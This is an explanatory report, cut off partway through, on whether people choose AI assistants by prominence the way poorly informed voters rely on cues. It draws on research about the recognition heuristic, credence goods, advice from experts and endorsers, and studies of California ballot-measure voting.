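# Do people choose AI assistants the way poorly informed voters choose candidates?

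## The claim and the terms it needs

AI assistants are general-purpose products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that people talk to or hand work to. Few people who use or buy one can check how safe it is. One proposed explanation of how they choose, drawn from research on elections, is that they go by prominence, much as voters who know little about the candidates often go by something easy to notice, such as a familiar name. Prominence means how widely people know and talk about an assistant or its provider (the company that makes or sells it), on social media and elsewhere. On this account, people use prominence in place of a safety record, meaning the documented facts about a provider's incidents, test results and safety practices. A safety record does not include the principles that a company announces.

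Suppose a woman wants help with letters to her landlord and with questions about her blood pressure tablets. Before she installs an assistant, she can see what each one costs and which ones her friends mention. After a week of use, she knows whether the letters read well. She still cannot see how often the assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines, or who at the provider can read what she typed.

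Now suppose a procurement officer has to choose an assistant for a city's four thousand employees. The officer can send the providers written questions, run a trial in one department, and get promises in a contract. But many of the answers will come from the sellers, the trial will cover only a few weeks of ordinary work, and once the contract is signed the officer cannot watch what happens on the provider's servers. The officer can find out more than the woman can, but what remains hidden is much the same.

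Economists have begun to model this problem for AI. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) assumes that users often cannot tell whether a system is broadly reliable before they commit to it. Its experimental market has a single price because sellers of poor systems imitate sellers of good ones, so buyers learn nothing about quality from the price. This is an assumption of the design, not a finding about real assistants, but it shows how little information buyers may have.

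### Why a voter may stay uninformed

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) gives the classic reason why a sensible person might not learn about candidates. Even free information takes time, and Downs applied the ordinary economic rule that people should acquire more of it only while they expect to gain more than they give up. A voter's expected gain is tiny. If the better party would be worth 10,000 dollars to her, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, then knowing for certain which party is better is worth one cent. Downs concluded that political ignorance is a reasonable response to life in a large democracy and "is not a result of unpatriotic apathy." He allowed exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close race, or want to sway other voters or the government.

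Downs saw that the result is bad for everyone. All citizens would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each benefits whether or not they do any of the reading, so each leaves it to others. They are left with the "free" information they pick up without trying, from small talk, a newspaper at the barber's or the car radio. Downs added that this information is open to influence, because persuaders pass on only the facts that favour their side, and those with money can reach more people. Both points carry over easily to a product that people hear about mainly through social media.

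Downs explained why voters know little. The political scientist Samuel Popkin built on his work but was more interested in how voters manage with what they know. Popkin (1991), in *The Reasoning Voter*, called their method low-information rationality, popularly known as "gut" reasoning. People combine scraps of information from daily life, the media and past campaigns, and fill in the rest from what they already believe about the world. One of Popkin's examples is Rockefeller eating a knish, a pastry associated with New York's Jewish community. Another is George Wallace, the southern governor who had promised "segregation forever", crowning a black beauty queen. Popkin thought such scenes, which journalists might dismiss as fluff, gave voters real information about where each man now stood with a minority group, and that voters were right to use it. Much of this was a framework for later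 research, and Popkin described parts of it as untested conjecture. *The Irrational Electorate*, in the Wilson Quarterly, is more sceptical. It describes Popkin's book as one of many optimistic works from the 1990s whose writers accepted that voters were inattentive but denied that their decisions suffered much for it.

### Where a buyer differs from a voter

Popkin himself warned that voting "is not like buying a television set." A shopper who spends an extra hour comparing televisions gets a better one, whereas a voter who spends an extra hour studying the candidates casts a better vote but almost certainly gets the same government. The woman with the blood pressure tablets is in the shopper's position, since she will use whichever assistant she picks. Downs's reason for staying ignorant therefore does not apply to her, at least where her own safety is concerned. If she remains uninformed,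 the likelier reasons are that she can't get the facts or that she expects the assistants to be much alike.

His argument does apply again to harms that fall on other people. If an assistant helps a stranger commit fraud, her choice of a different one would have done little to prevent it, and she would benefit from a careful industry whether or not she had checked anything herself. The procurement officer's position is mixed, because one decision settles the matter for the whole city but the officer bears only a small part of the consequences.

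Another difference is that voters have a practical reason to find out whom others support, since a candidate wins only when enough people vote together, whereas an assistant writes the same letter however many people use it. Popkin was also reluctant to explain votes by popularity alone. He studied the presidential primary campaigns of three candidates who had been little known, Jimmy Carter in 1976, George Bush in 1980 and Gary Hart in 1984, and objected to the view that voters who moved to them had simply jumped on a bandwagon. He argued that these voters were responding to differences over the direction of the party. Someone who picks an assistant because its name is everywhere is relying on a less informative cue than the knish. The idea of low-information voting therefore supports the general claim that people make do with cues, but gives much less support to the claim that fame is the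 cue they use.

### Cues, heuristics and recognition

A cue is an easily observed fact that a person uses to judge something hard to observe. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses few cues and ignores other information. The word does not imply a mistake. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, define heuristics as "efficient cognitive processes that ignore information" and argue that ignoring some of it can make a judgement more accurate.

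The rule closest to the claim about assistants is the recognition heuristic, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) set out in *Models of Ecological Rationality* for choices between two options. A person who recognises only one option judges it to be higher on whatever quality is in question. To illustrate this, they asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The sample is too small to establish much, but the example shows how ignorance can help. Big cities get talked about, so an unfamiliar name probably belongs to a smaller place. The same can hold for facts that outsiders can't look up. A university may keep the size of its endowment confidential, but if rich universities appear in the newspapers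 more often, a reader who has only noticed the names can make a fair guess. For AI providers, the value of the cue depends on whether news and chatter about them reflect their safety, which is a separate question.

The recognition heuristic applies only when one of the names is new to the person, and someone hesitating between ChatGPT and Gemini has probably heard of both. For that case, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, describe a different rule, the fluency heuristic, by which people favour the name they recognise faster. They also restrict the recognition heuristic to inferences about facts, so it doesn't cover a buyer who picks the famous assistant because the name feels comfortable, without inferring anything about how it behaves. Nor does the rule apply when people already know the answer. Most people recognise the name of Bernard Madoff, the money manager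 behind a vast fraud, but they don't conclude that he was reputable, because they know about the fraud. Similarly, people who know that a provider became famous through an accident wouldn't use this rule to infer that it is safe.

### What a buyer can find out, and when

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can learn about them. Buyers can judge some before purchase, such as the look of clothes in a shop, and others only through use, such as the taste of a wine. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality may stay hidden even after use. Repairs are the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) adds the example of a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar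 city, who arrives without knowing whether the driver took the shortest route.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that the term has since acquired two meanings. Dulleck and his coauthors use it for cases like the repair, where customers can feel the benefit but do not know what they needed. Other economists use it for qualities that are hard to judge even after purchase, such as whether a fishing fleet caught the tuna by methods that spare dolphins. The buyer knows what she wants, but eating the tuna will not show her whether she got it. An assistant's safety is much more like the tuna case than the repair. In this report, a credence property is a quality that a buyer cannot judge reliably even after using the product.

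A single assistant has qualities of every kind. People can see its price before they buy. They learn how well it writes by using it, quickly and at little cost if there is a free version.

The rate of rare harmful answers is a credence property. Suppose one answer in ten thousand is seriously harmful. A person who asks ten questions a day has about a 70 per cent chance of going a year without getting a harmful answer. With an assistant that gave such answers twice as often, the chance would still be nearly 50 per cent. So a year without trouble is weak evidence about which of the two assistants she has, and it is weaker still if she would not notice that a confident answer about her medication was wrong.

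Anyone can read a provider's privacy policy before signing up, but how the provider actually handles data is a credence property, because a user whose conversations leak may never find out or may never trace the leak to its source.

The comparison with voters is worth making because buyers can't count on use to correct a mistake about a credence property such as safety. A poor cue does little damage if use soon corrects the bad choice, but a buyer who starts with a wrong belief about safety may keep it for years.

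### Three readings of the claim

"People choose assistants by prominence" can mean at least three things. All of these meanings fit the observation that the best-known assistants have the most users, but they lead to different predictions.

The mildest reading is filtering, in which prominence decides which assistants a person considers at all. The woman compares two assistants because she has heard of only two, and picks the one that writes better letters. She doesn't need to believe anything about the safety of the others. If filtering explains people's choices, lesser-known assistants lose mainly because people don't think of them. Most of a famous assistant's advantage should then disappear if she is shown an unknown one beside it, with the same information about each.

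Inference is a stronger claim. It means that people take an assistant's prominence as evidence that it is safe, perhaps reasoning that so many users would have noticed a problem. To support this claim, a researcher would need to vary only how popular an assistant appears, and find that people judge the popular one safer and that this judgement changes what they choose. Popularity should also matter less once people have good direct information about safety. Believing that a popular assistant must write well does not count, because that is an inference about a different quality.

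Another possibility is neglect, where people choose without weighing safety at all and so need no cue for it. If people neglect safety, their choices should stay the same even when clear, credible safety information is placed where they cannot miss it. Unchanged behaviour after a scandal is weaker evidence of neglect, because many users may not have heard the news.

Prominence stands in for a safety record only under the inference reading, in which people assume that a well-known assistant is safe. Under filtering, prominence determines which assistants people consider. Under neglect, people ignore safety, so nothing stands in for a safety record. The readings can be true of different people, or of one person at different stages, as when someone considers only famous assistants and then ignores safety when choosing among them.

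In a survey, neglect can easily look like inference. A person who has never thought about which of two assistants is safer will probably still answer when asked, and the obvious answer is the famous name. Popkin quotes psychologists who hold that people construct their preferences while answering rather than reading them off a master list. If beliefs about safety form in the same way, finding them in a survey doesn't show that they influenced the choice.

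### Explanations that need no cue

Four ordinary causes, the simplest of which is price, could also concentrate users on the best-known assistants. If the famous assistants have free versions and a rival does not, people may be choosing based on price. In that case, a change in price should affect which assistant they use, even when a change in fame does not.

Defaults are harder to separate from prominence. When a phone maker installs one assistant on every handset, or an employer turns one on in the office software, millions of people use it without having chosen it, and that use makes it well known. Comparing people who had a default with people who had to find an assistant themselves would help separate the two.

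Habit keeps people using the same product, whatever led them to choose it. This can be sensible. In its account of how consumers gather information, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes a shopper who has once worked out which dishwashing detergent is cheapest and can rely on memory until prices change. Continued use of an assistant is therefore weak evidence about cue-taking, and first choices and switches are more informative.

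Satisfaction from use is probably the most serious rival explanation. People who like an assistant keep using it and tell their friends, so a good product gains both users and prominence even if nobody treats popularity as a sign of anything. Satisfied users may also come to think an assistant is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. Their cue for safety would then be their own experience, not the provider's fame. The FTC's account gives a reason to distrust that cue, since personal experience works best for cheap, frequently bought goods with "no hidden health or safety risks".

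## When a shortcut leads to a good choice

If price, defaults, habit and satisfaction don't explain everything, and some people pick the assistant whose name they know, they may still be choosing well. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculated how often a person who follows the recognition heuristic will pick the better of two options. The result depends on how closely fame correlates with quality, how many of the names the person recognises, and how much she knows beyond the names.

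### The model, pair by pair

Suppose a person recognises n of N options and takes a test that contains every possible pair, picking the better option in each. If she recognises only one of the two, she picks that one. Her chance of being right is then a, the recognition validity, which is the proportion of such pairs in which the recognised option is better. If she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time. If she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows about them and is right with probability b.

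There are N(N−1)/2 pairs altogether. She recognises one name in n(N−n) of them, neither name in (N−n)(N−n−1)/2, and both in n(n−1)/2. Multiplying each count by the matching chance of a right answer, adding up and dividing by the total number of pairs gives her score:

share correct = [n(N−n)a + (N−n)(N−n−1)/4 + n(n−1)b/2] ÷ [N(N−1)/2]

In an invented example, a buyer recognises four of eight assistants, and "better" means safer. When she recognises both names in a pair, what she knows gets her the right answer 60 per cent of the time, so b is 0.6. Eight assistants make 28 pairs. She recognises one name in 16 of them, neither in six and both in six. She can expect to get three right from the pairs where she guesses and 3.6 from the pairs where she recognises both. The other 16 pairs depend on a. If a is 0.8, she gets 12.8 of them right by choosing the name she recognises, which brings her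 total to 19.4 out of 28, or about 69 per cent. A friend who recognises all eight names cannot use the heuristic and scores 60 per cent.

If fame is unrelated to safety, a is 0.5 and the buyer's score drops to about 52 per cent. If the famous assistants tend to be slightly less safe and a is 0.4, she scores about 46 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Here are the scores for other numbers of recognised names, with b still at 0.6.

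| Names recognised, out of eight | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 46% |
| 4 | 69% | 52% | 46% |
| 6 | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| 8 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

When a is 0.8, a person who has heard of only two assistants does better than one who has heard of them all. Learning a new name helps in pairs where she used to guess, because she can now go by recognition, but it hurts in pairs where she used to go by recognition, because she now has to rely on her weaker knowledge. Once she recognises most of the names, she has few guesses left to improve, so each further name makes her choices worse overall.

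Goldstein and Gigerenzer proved that, if a and b stay constant, some degree of ignorance beats full recognition whenever a is greater than b. This is because someone who knows seven of the eight names answers exactly as the friend does, except in the seven pairs that include the unfamiliar name, where she is right with probability a instead of b. The buyer who knows only four names must also guess blindly in six pairs, so she does better than the friend only if a exceeds about 64 per cent.

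This can happen even if the validities change. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had a computer program learn the names of 83 German cities in order of fame, and tested it on which of two cities was larger. Even with two useful facts about every city, the program did worse when it recognised all 83 than when it recognised just 23. The effect is small in people. Fifty-two students in Chicago averaged 71.4 per cent on pairs of German cities and 71.1 per cent on pairs of American ones, although they knew far more about America.

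The friend loses in the example because her knowledge is poor. If she could read a trustworthy safety test of every assistant and b rose to 0.95, she would score 95 per cent, while the buyer who recognised only four names would score about 77 per cent. The model is therefore not an argument against giving people safety information, though it does suggest that a little bad information can be worse than none.

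The test also draws its pairs at random, but real buyers don't choose between random pairs. A buyer choosing between two household names recognizes both, so a doesn't apply and the accuracy of the choice depends on b. In their 2011 review of research on the heuristic, Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that when there are many options, people may use recognition to narrow the list to a few before looking closely at any of them. People who did this would be using recognition to filter the options rather than to infer which one is best.

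### Where fame gets its information

Fame can indicate a hidden quality only if something connects the two. For cities, newspapers provide much of that connection. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the Chicago Tribune articles that mentioned each large German city and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. Coverage correlated with population at 0.70. Recognition correlated more strongly with coverage (0.79) than with population (0.60). Big cities that newspapers seldom mentioned, such as Essen and Dortmund, were less familiar than their size would suggest.

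Fame can also be a good guide to one quality and useless for another. The 2011 review describes an experiment by the psychologist Rüdiger Pohl in which people compared Swiss cities. Recognition correctly indicated which city had more inhabitants 86 per cent of the time, but which lay further from the centre of Switzerland only 51 per cent of the time. A provider's fame could likewise be an excellent guide to how many customers it has, a fair guide to how well its assistant writes, and no guide to how it handles their data.

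Participants seem to have noticed the difference. They chose the recognised city in 89 per cent of the population questions but in only 54 per cent of the distance questions. In *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, Pohl (2011) explains that the lower figure includes some participants who nearly always named the recognised city as the more distant one and others who nearly always named the unrecognised city. Pohl suggests that they may have had nothing but recognition to go on. Buyers with no other information might also treat fame as a sign of safety without good reason.

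Companies can buy recognition, too. Goldstein and Gigerenzer note that a firm may prefer to spend money on advertising rather than on improving its product. They mention the clothing company Benetton, whose shocking advertisements gave no information about its clothes but made the name famous. In their own small experiment, 16 residents of Munich saw the names of American cities repeatedly over four weeks. By the end, when choosing between a city they knew only from the experiment and one they had never seen, they judged the city they knew to be larger 74 per cent of the time. Their accuracy on a set of questions from the first week fell from about 75 to 71 per cent.

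If safe and unsafe providers advertise equally, advertising should push *a* towards 0.5. It could push *a* below 0.5 if careless providers put the money they save on safety into publicity. News coverage could also lower *a*, because accidents are more newsworthy than safe operation. The actual value of *a* for AI providers has to be measured, which a later section discusses.

One argument for trusting familiar things is that some dangers are too rare or too serious to learn about by trial and error. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with wild rats, which prefer foods they have smelled on another rat's breath. A food that other rats have eaten and survived is unlikely to be a quick poison. But the rats also ate the food when the rat they had smelled it on was sick. An assistant's popularity is similarly limited evidence that it is safe. If millions of people use it, it probably doesn't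 do frequent and obvious harm, because they would have noticed. They would be much less likely to notice rare harm, or harm that nobody could trace to the assistant.

### Do people really ignore everything else?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer claimed that when a person recognises only one of two options, she chooses it without looking further, and nothing else she might recall about it can reverse her choice. Psychologists call such a rule non-compensatory because other evidence cannot outweigh the deciding cue. If the claim is right, a buyer who has heard of only one of two assistants will choose it even if she knows that its provider publishes no test results.

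In a test of the claim, 21 students learned that German cities with a team in the top football league are usually larger than cities without one. They then had to say which was larger, a city they recognised but had just learned had no team, or a city they had never heard of. They picked the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases, or 92 per cent.

However, the contrary evidence in this test was weak. From what the students had learned, an unfamiliar city had only a 5 in 22 chance of having a football team. A student going by football alone should therefore have expected the unfamiliar city to be larger only about 56 per cent of the time, whereas choosing the recognised city was right in about 80 per cent of pairs for Chicago students. A student who weighed both correctly would also have chosen the recognised city, so the result doesn't show whether the students ignored the football evidence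 or gave it about the right weight.

Two other psychologists, Richter and Späth, used a stronger cue. They taught German participants whether certain American cities had an international airport, which participants in a pilot study had judged a good sign of size. Participants chose the recognised city 98 per cent of the time when they knew it had an airport, 95 per cent when they had no information, and 82 per cent when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people take other cues into account. Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked them for the individual results and found that most participants had chosen the recognised city at least 97 per cent of the time even when they knew the city had no airport, while a minority who responded differently had lowered the average. In a similar study by other researchers, about half of the participants chose the recognised option in every trial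 despite knowing three things that counted against it.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein also complained that their critics kept inferring that people weigh cues but didn't specify how people do it. They knew of one study that had tested specific alternatives, on forecasts of election results. None of the five models it tested that combined recognition with other cues predicted people's judgements better than recognition alone.

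Pohl doubts that people often recognise something without remembering anything else about it. To greet a neighbour in the street, they need to remember who it is, because a face that only feels familiar might belong to a famous actor or to someone they dislike. Similarly, people tend to recognise a city as a state capital or as the home of a car maker, and this knowledge probably comes to mind together with the name. A choice that seems to rest on recognition alone may then depend on why people recognise the name. Almost everyone who knows the name ChatGPT also knows something else about it.

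The two sides have since moved closer together. Gigerenzer and Goldstein now say that people first judge whether recognition is a good guide to the question, then decide whether to use it. In *Recognition-based judgments and decisions*, Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch (2011) describe editing a special issue on the subject as an "adversarial collaboration" and discuss why the field found it so hard to agree on the facts. Some critics go further, such as Castela, who argues in *The Memory State Heuristic* that psychologists should replace the original rule with one that describes the underlying memory processes in more detail. But *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* reports that researchers now agree the heuristic describes some people in some circumstances, especially when a task makes them want to save effort.

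Choosing an assistant is more like shopping than like answering questions about cities. Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks (2010), in *I like what I know*, found in two shopping experiments that recognition strongly influenced people's preferences but was not the only influence. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes this work and a later study, and explains that people mostly chose brands they recognised over brands they didn't, but how often they did so depended on what else they learned about the products. Gigerenzer and Goldstein could reply that their rule covers only facts that people retrieve from memory. That may be a fair defence of the rule, but the rule then doesn't apply to someone reading a comparison of two assistants, and the shopping experiments are better evidence of how she will choose.

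A well-known name may also change how people experience a product. The 2011 review describes an experiment in which most people preferred a high-quality peanut butter when they tasted it without a label. When it came in a jar with an unknown brand name, only 20 per cent preferred it, while 73 per cent chose a low-quality peanut butter with a familiar name. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, people chose the familiar label three quarters of the time. Either people ignored their own taste or the name changed what they tasted. This suggests that fame does more than get a product considered, since people had the unknown brands in front of them too. The experiment doesn't show that anyone thought the familiar brand was safer.

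So people choosing an assistant will probably often give a lot of weight to a familiar name, though good information about the alternatives should change some of their minds. Choosing by committee may not reduce the name's influence. The 2011 review mentions groups of three in which one member recognised only one of two cities, while the other members knew both and thought the one the first member didn't recognise was larger. These groups usually chose the city that their least knowledgeable member recognised.

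### When advice is worth following

A buyer who can't judge safety herself can also ask someone who knows more. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied when this works for voters in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the argument. In it, a listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who may be lying, tells her that one is better or worse. She doesn't know which option is better for her, whether the speaker wants the same outcome, or whether he knows anything about the choice.

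In the model, a speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. Lupia proved that she is therefore right to believe him only if he is more likely than not to share her interests and might know the answer.

A simplified version shows why. Let c be the chance that the speaker shares her interests and k the chance that he knows the answer. Suppose each option is equally likely to be the better one, and a speaker who knows nothing is equally likely to recommend either. His advice is then right with probability 1/2 + k(c − 1/2). An expert who is probably on her side, with k at 0.8 and c at 0.9, is right 82 per cent of the time. If the expert is as likely to be against her as on her side, his advice is no better than a guess. A friend who is just as likely as the first expert to share her interests, but who probably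 doesn't know the answer, with k at 0.1, is right 54 per cent of the time.

Outside forces can give a listener reason to trust a speaker whose motives she doubts. If the penalty for lying is greater than what he would gain from it, he will tell the truth whatever he wants her to do. Checking can also be enough. In the model, an outside check sometimes replaces the speaker's statement with the truth. If this happens 60 per cent of the time, what the listener hears is right at least that often, even when the speaker is a habitual liar. Lupia and McCubbins also considered speakers who must give something up to speak. A speaker who does so shows that the outcome matters to him, but not whose side he is on.

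A speaker persuades people if they believe he is knowledgeable and on their side. Whether they then choose well depends on whether that belief is correct. Lupia and McCubbins tested this in a laboratory, where volunteers earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden rolls of a die determined whether he knew the result and whether he earned money when the volunteers were right or when they were wrong. In some trials, the adviser faced a penalty for lying or a chance that his statement would be checked. Lupia concluded from these and other experiments that people can choose competently without detailed knowledge if such conditions hold.

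They also ran a survey experiment with 1,464 people, some of whom heard that a talk show host, either Limbaugh or Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. Lupia concluded that how much people thought the host knew and how far they thought they agreed with him mattered most. The effect of a shared ideology depended on those two beliefs, but their effect did not depend on ideology. *Sex and the ballot box* (Burnett and McCubbins, 2013), a study of two California ballot measures, one on abortion and one on same-sex marriage, similarly found that an endorsement persuaded only voters who trusted its source.

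When an influencer recommends an assistant, her followers may feel that she is one of them. If the provider is paying her, that feeling may be wrong, and telling them about the payment would correct it. An unpaid, sincere influencer who has used the assistant knows how well it writes, but she has no way of knowing how often it gives dangerous advice about medicines or who can read her conversations. Her honesty doesn't help on those questions, because k is close to zero.

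The provider knows more about its product than anyone outside. It shares its customers' interest in a product that works, but it loses sales if it admits to faults. A buyer therefore has reason to believe it only if lying is expensive, which depends on both the penalty and the chance of exposure. If a false safety claim brought in an extra 10 million dollars and had a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, the penalty would have to exceed 200 million dollars to make the lie unprofitable on average. Safety is a credence property, meaning that customers can't easily judge it even after using the product. They will rarely expose the lie themselves, so someone else has to be able to inspect the product.

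An independent tester could give buyers a reliable shortcut if it really is independent and has enough access to the product. If the provider pays for the test and can hire a more lenient tester next year, the tester's interests are in doubt. If the tester sees only what any customer sees, it may know little about what happens on the provider's servers. Publishing the methods helps because rivals and critics can then repeat the test and publicly expose any mistakes. But the buyer usually sees only a badge or a score, and has to trust that the tester was independent and had enough access.

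Popularity works as advice from other users. Their motives are almost ideal, since they want a safe assistant for themselves, but they can't observe a credence property such as safety any better than a new user can. Having many such users doesn't make up for the fact that none of them has seen the safety record, and some of them chose the assistant because the others did. They do know whether it writes good letters. Popularity is therefore a sensible reason to try an assistant but a weak reason to trust it with medical questions.

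### What checking is worth

Lupia and McCubbins observed that people also make choices with limited information outside politics. In a 1998 Newswise announcement of their book, they point out that people take medicines without knowing all the conditions under which they are harmful, and buy houses knowing little or nothing about the neighbours. The information is available, they argue, but paying attention to it isn't worth the effort.

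Checking the options is worth far more to a buyer than to a voter. Suppose, for illustration, that some checking would raise a person's chance of choosing the better option by 20 percentage points. If the better government is worth $10,000 more to a voter than the worse one, but her vote has only a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, checking is worth 0.2 × $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or $0.0002. The better assistant may be worth only $50 more to a buyer than the worse one, but her choice is certain to decide which one she gets, so checking is worth 0.2 × $50, or $10. If both value their time at $20 an hour, checking is worth up to half an hour of the buyer's time and less than a twentieth of a second of the voter's.

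Twenty points may be too high an estimate for safety. If half an hour of reading raises the buyer's chance of choosing well by only one point, it is worth 50 cents, and she could spend the time better. Her choice counts for more than a voter's, but she may still be sensible to remain ignorant because checking tells her little. A later section covers how much buyers can learn from trials.

A buyer can also change her mind, often by cancelling within a month or using two assistants side by side, while a voter has to live for years with whatever government the others chose. Checking beforehand therefore matters less, at least for qualities that show up in use. If she will find out one month into a twelve-month period that she picked the worse writer, the mistake costs her about 4 dollars instead of 50, and checking first is worth less than a dollar. Picking the famous assistant and seeing how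 it goes is then a good method.

Switching does much less for safety, because she may never find a reason to leave while using the assistant, and the whole 50 dollars then remains at stake. Cancelling also doesn't undo a leak of her conversations. A second assistant can help with some dangers, because if the two disagree about her blood pressure tablets, she knows to ask a pharmacist. But they may both be wrong even when they agree, and she has now given her medical questions to two companies instead of one.

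### When the harm falls on someone else

These calculations cover only harm to the person who uses the assistant, and the results are very different when other people bear the harm. Suppose an assistant with ten million subscribers helps criminals take 10 million dollars a year from strangers. Suppose also, generously, that the provider would reduce the fraud in proportion to the customers it lost. One departure would then prevent about a dollar of harm a year. If checking makes a subscriber 20 points more likely to choose the safer assistant, it is worth about 20 cents a year. Nearly all of that benefit goes to strangers. Her own share, as one possible victim among many, is far less than a cent, so in this respect she is back in the voter's position.

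A real provider would probably not react to a single cancellation. It might act once cancellations passed a certain level. Only the customer who took them past that level would then have made a difference, much as a vote matters only when the other votes are tied.

Someone who cares about other people may still have a reason to check, because the calculation for the voter counted only her own gain. If a better government is also worth 100 dollars to each of ten million other citizens, and she cares about their gains as much as her own, the same 20 points are worth about 20 dollars to her. A buyer who cares about strangers can reason in the same way, although in the fraud example the result is only 20 cents. Both would be acting out of conscience, and a provider can't count on its customers to have enough of it to keep watch on its behaviour.

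An organisation has more at stake. When the procurement officer chooses for four thousand city employees and the options differ by 50 dollars per employee, the same improvement in the odds is worth 40,000 dollars to the city, enough to pay for a serious test. The contract gives the city little more power than a single subscriber has to prevent fraud on strangers, because it accounts for only one in 2,500 of the provider's subscriptions. But a provider is probably more willing to answer a city that asks about fraud before signing than to consider why one customer left.

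## What studies of poorly informed voters found

Lupia's work on advice grew out of a 1988 election in which Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance. Premiums were high and rising fast, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million. Most of the money came from the insurance industry, which passed some of it through groups that looked like consumer organisations. Neither major party backed any of the proposals, so voters could not rely on party loyalty.

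### Voting like the well informed

*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used an exit poll to test whether voters knew what the proposals would do and where the insurance industry stood on each one. Voters who knew few facts about the proposals but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like voters who knew both. Those who knew neither voted differently, by 49 percentage points on one proposal.

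Lupia calls a voter competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. An exit poll can only approximate this test, because it compares her with better-informed voters, who may have had different preferences.

A later reanalysis of the same data found a flaw in the scoring. Voters had filled in a grid of four policies by five proposals, with one point for each correct box. Thirteen of the 20 boxes were correct if left empty, so someone who left the whole grid blank could have scored 13, when 10 was enough to count as well informed. Someone who ticked "don't know" got nothing for that row. More than half of the simulated voters who guessed in a plausible way also scored at least 10. The reanalysis gave a point for each correct tick, took one away for each wrong tick and ignored the blanks. The table shows how far each group's vote differed, under the new scoring,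 from that of the best-informed voters, who knew both the facts and the industry's position.

| Proposition | Knew only the industry's position, original scoring | Same group, new scoring | Knew neither, original scoring | Same group, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 points | 8.4 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
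| 106 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |

Knowing the industry's position still helps, but it no longer looks like a near-perfect substitute for knowing the facts. The result also depends on the cutoff between high and low knowledge. With a slightly stricter cutoff, voters on Proposition 103 who knew the facts but not the industry's position were 7 points away from the best-informed group, while voters who knew only the position were 10.5 points away.

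The study didn't assign voters to learn the industry's position, so those who knew it may have been more attentive in other ways. The cue was also unusually good because insurers understood the proposals and had an obvious interest in the outcome, so a driver who wanted cheaper cover could vote against the insurers' position. A comparable cue for assistants might be which safety rules a provider had lobbied against. People can't infer anyone's interests from a famous name, and Lupia's result gives little reason to expect fame to work as well.

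Two groups can also vote alike and both be mistaken. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, studied this with a November 2008 exit poll in San Diego on Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities generate half of their power from renewable sources by 2025. Student volunteers approached 2,053 voters at 13 polling places, and 1,002 took part. Early in the interview, the students asked whether people favoured much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills. Several minutes later they asked how people had voted, along with two factual questions about the measure and one about whether the gas and electricity companies supported it. The companies had opposed it and paid for most of a campaign costing nearly 30 million dollars.

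As in Lupia's study, people who knew the companies' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But about a quarter of all voters went against their own stated preference, and neither group did so measurably less often than the uninformed.

This evidence against shortcuts is weaker than it first appears. Only 2.4 per cent of voters answered all three knowledge questions correctly, so the poll could show little about very well-informed people. A single question about renewable energy is also a rough measure of what someone wants from a complicated law. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that a voter who liked solar power but opposed the measure because they thought it was badly drafted would count as having made a mistake. The sample was also unusually educated, with 72 per cent of the voters over 25 holding a college degree, about twice the share in the city.

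Most of the mistaken votes were against the measure. Of the voters who favoured renewable energy, 36 per cent voted against it, while only 12.5 per cent of those who opposed renewable energy voted for it. This fits an older idea that people who find a measure confusing vote no to be safe. A confused buyer can do something similar by keeping whatever assistant is already on her phone. If so, lack of information helps the product people already have, which may not be the most talked about.

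### Voting correctly

To judge whether shortcuts help voters, political scientists most often compare a person's vote with the correct vote, the one she would have cast with full information, given her own values. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, measured correct voting in a simulated presidential campaign.

The four experiments involved 657 American adults, aged 18 to 84, none of them currently at college. Participants first answered questions about their politics. Headings such as a candidate's stand on defence spending then scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time. Clicking on a heading opened the information behind it, but the other headings kept moving, so reading one item meant missing others. Every so often, a 20-second advertisement took over the screen. The simulated primary lasted about 22 minutes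 and the general election 12, and participants voted at the end of each. All the candidates were invented, so nobody began with a favourite.

Lau and Redlawsk worked out each person's correct vote from what she wanted and what she had chosen to read. If she looked up the same topic for at least two candidates, they assumed it mattered to her and counted it for every candidate in the race. If she looked it up for only one, they assumed she was just curious and left it out. They scored each item between −1 and +1 according to how well it suited her, and the candidate with the highest average was the correct choice.

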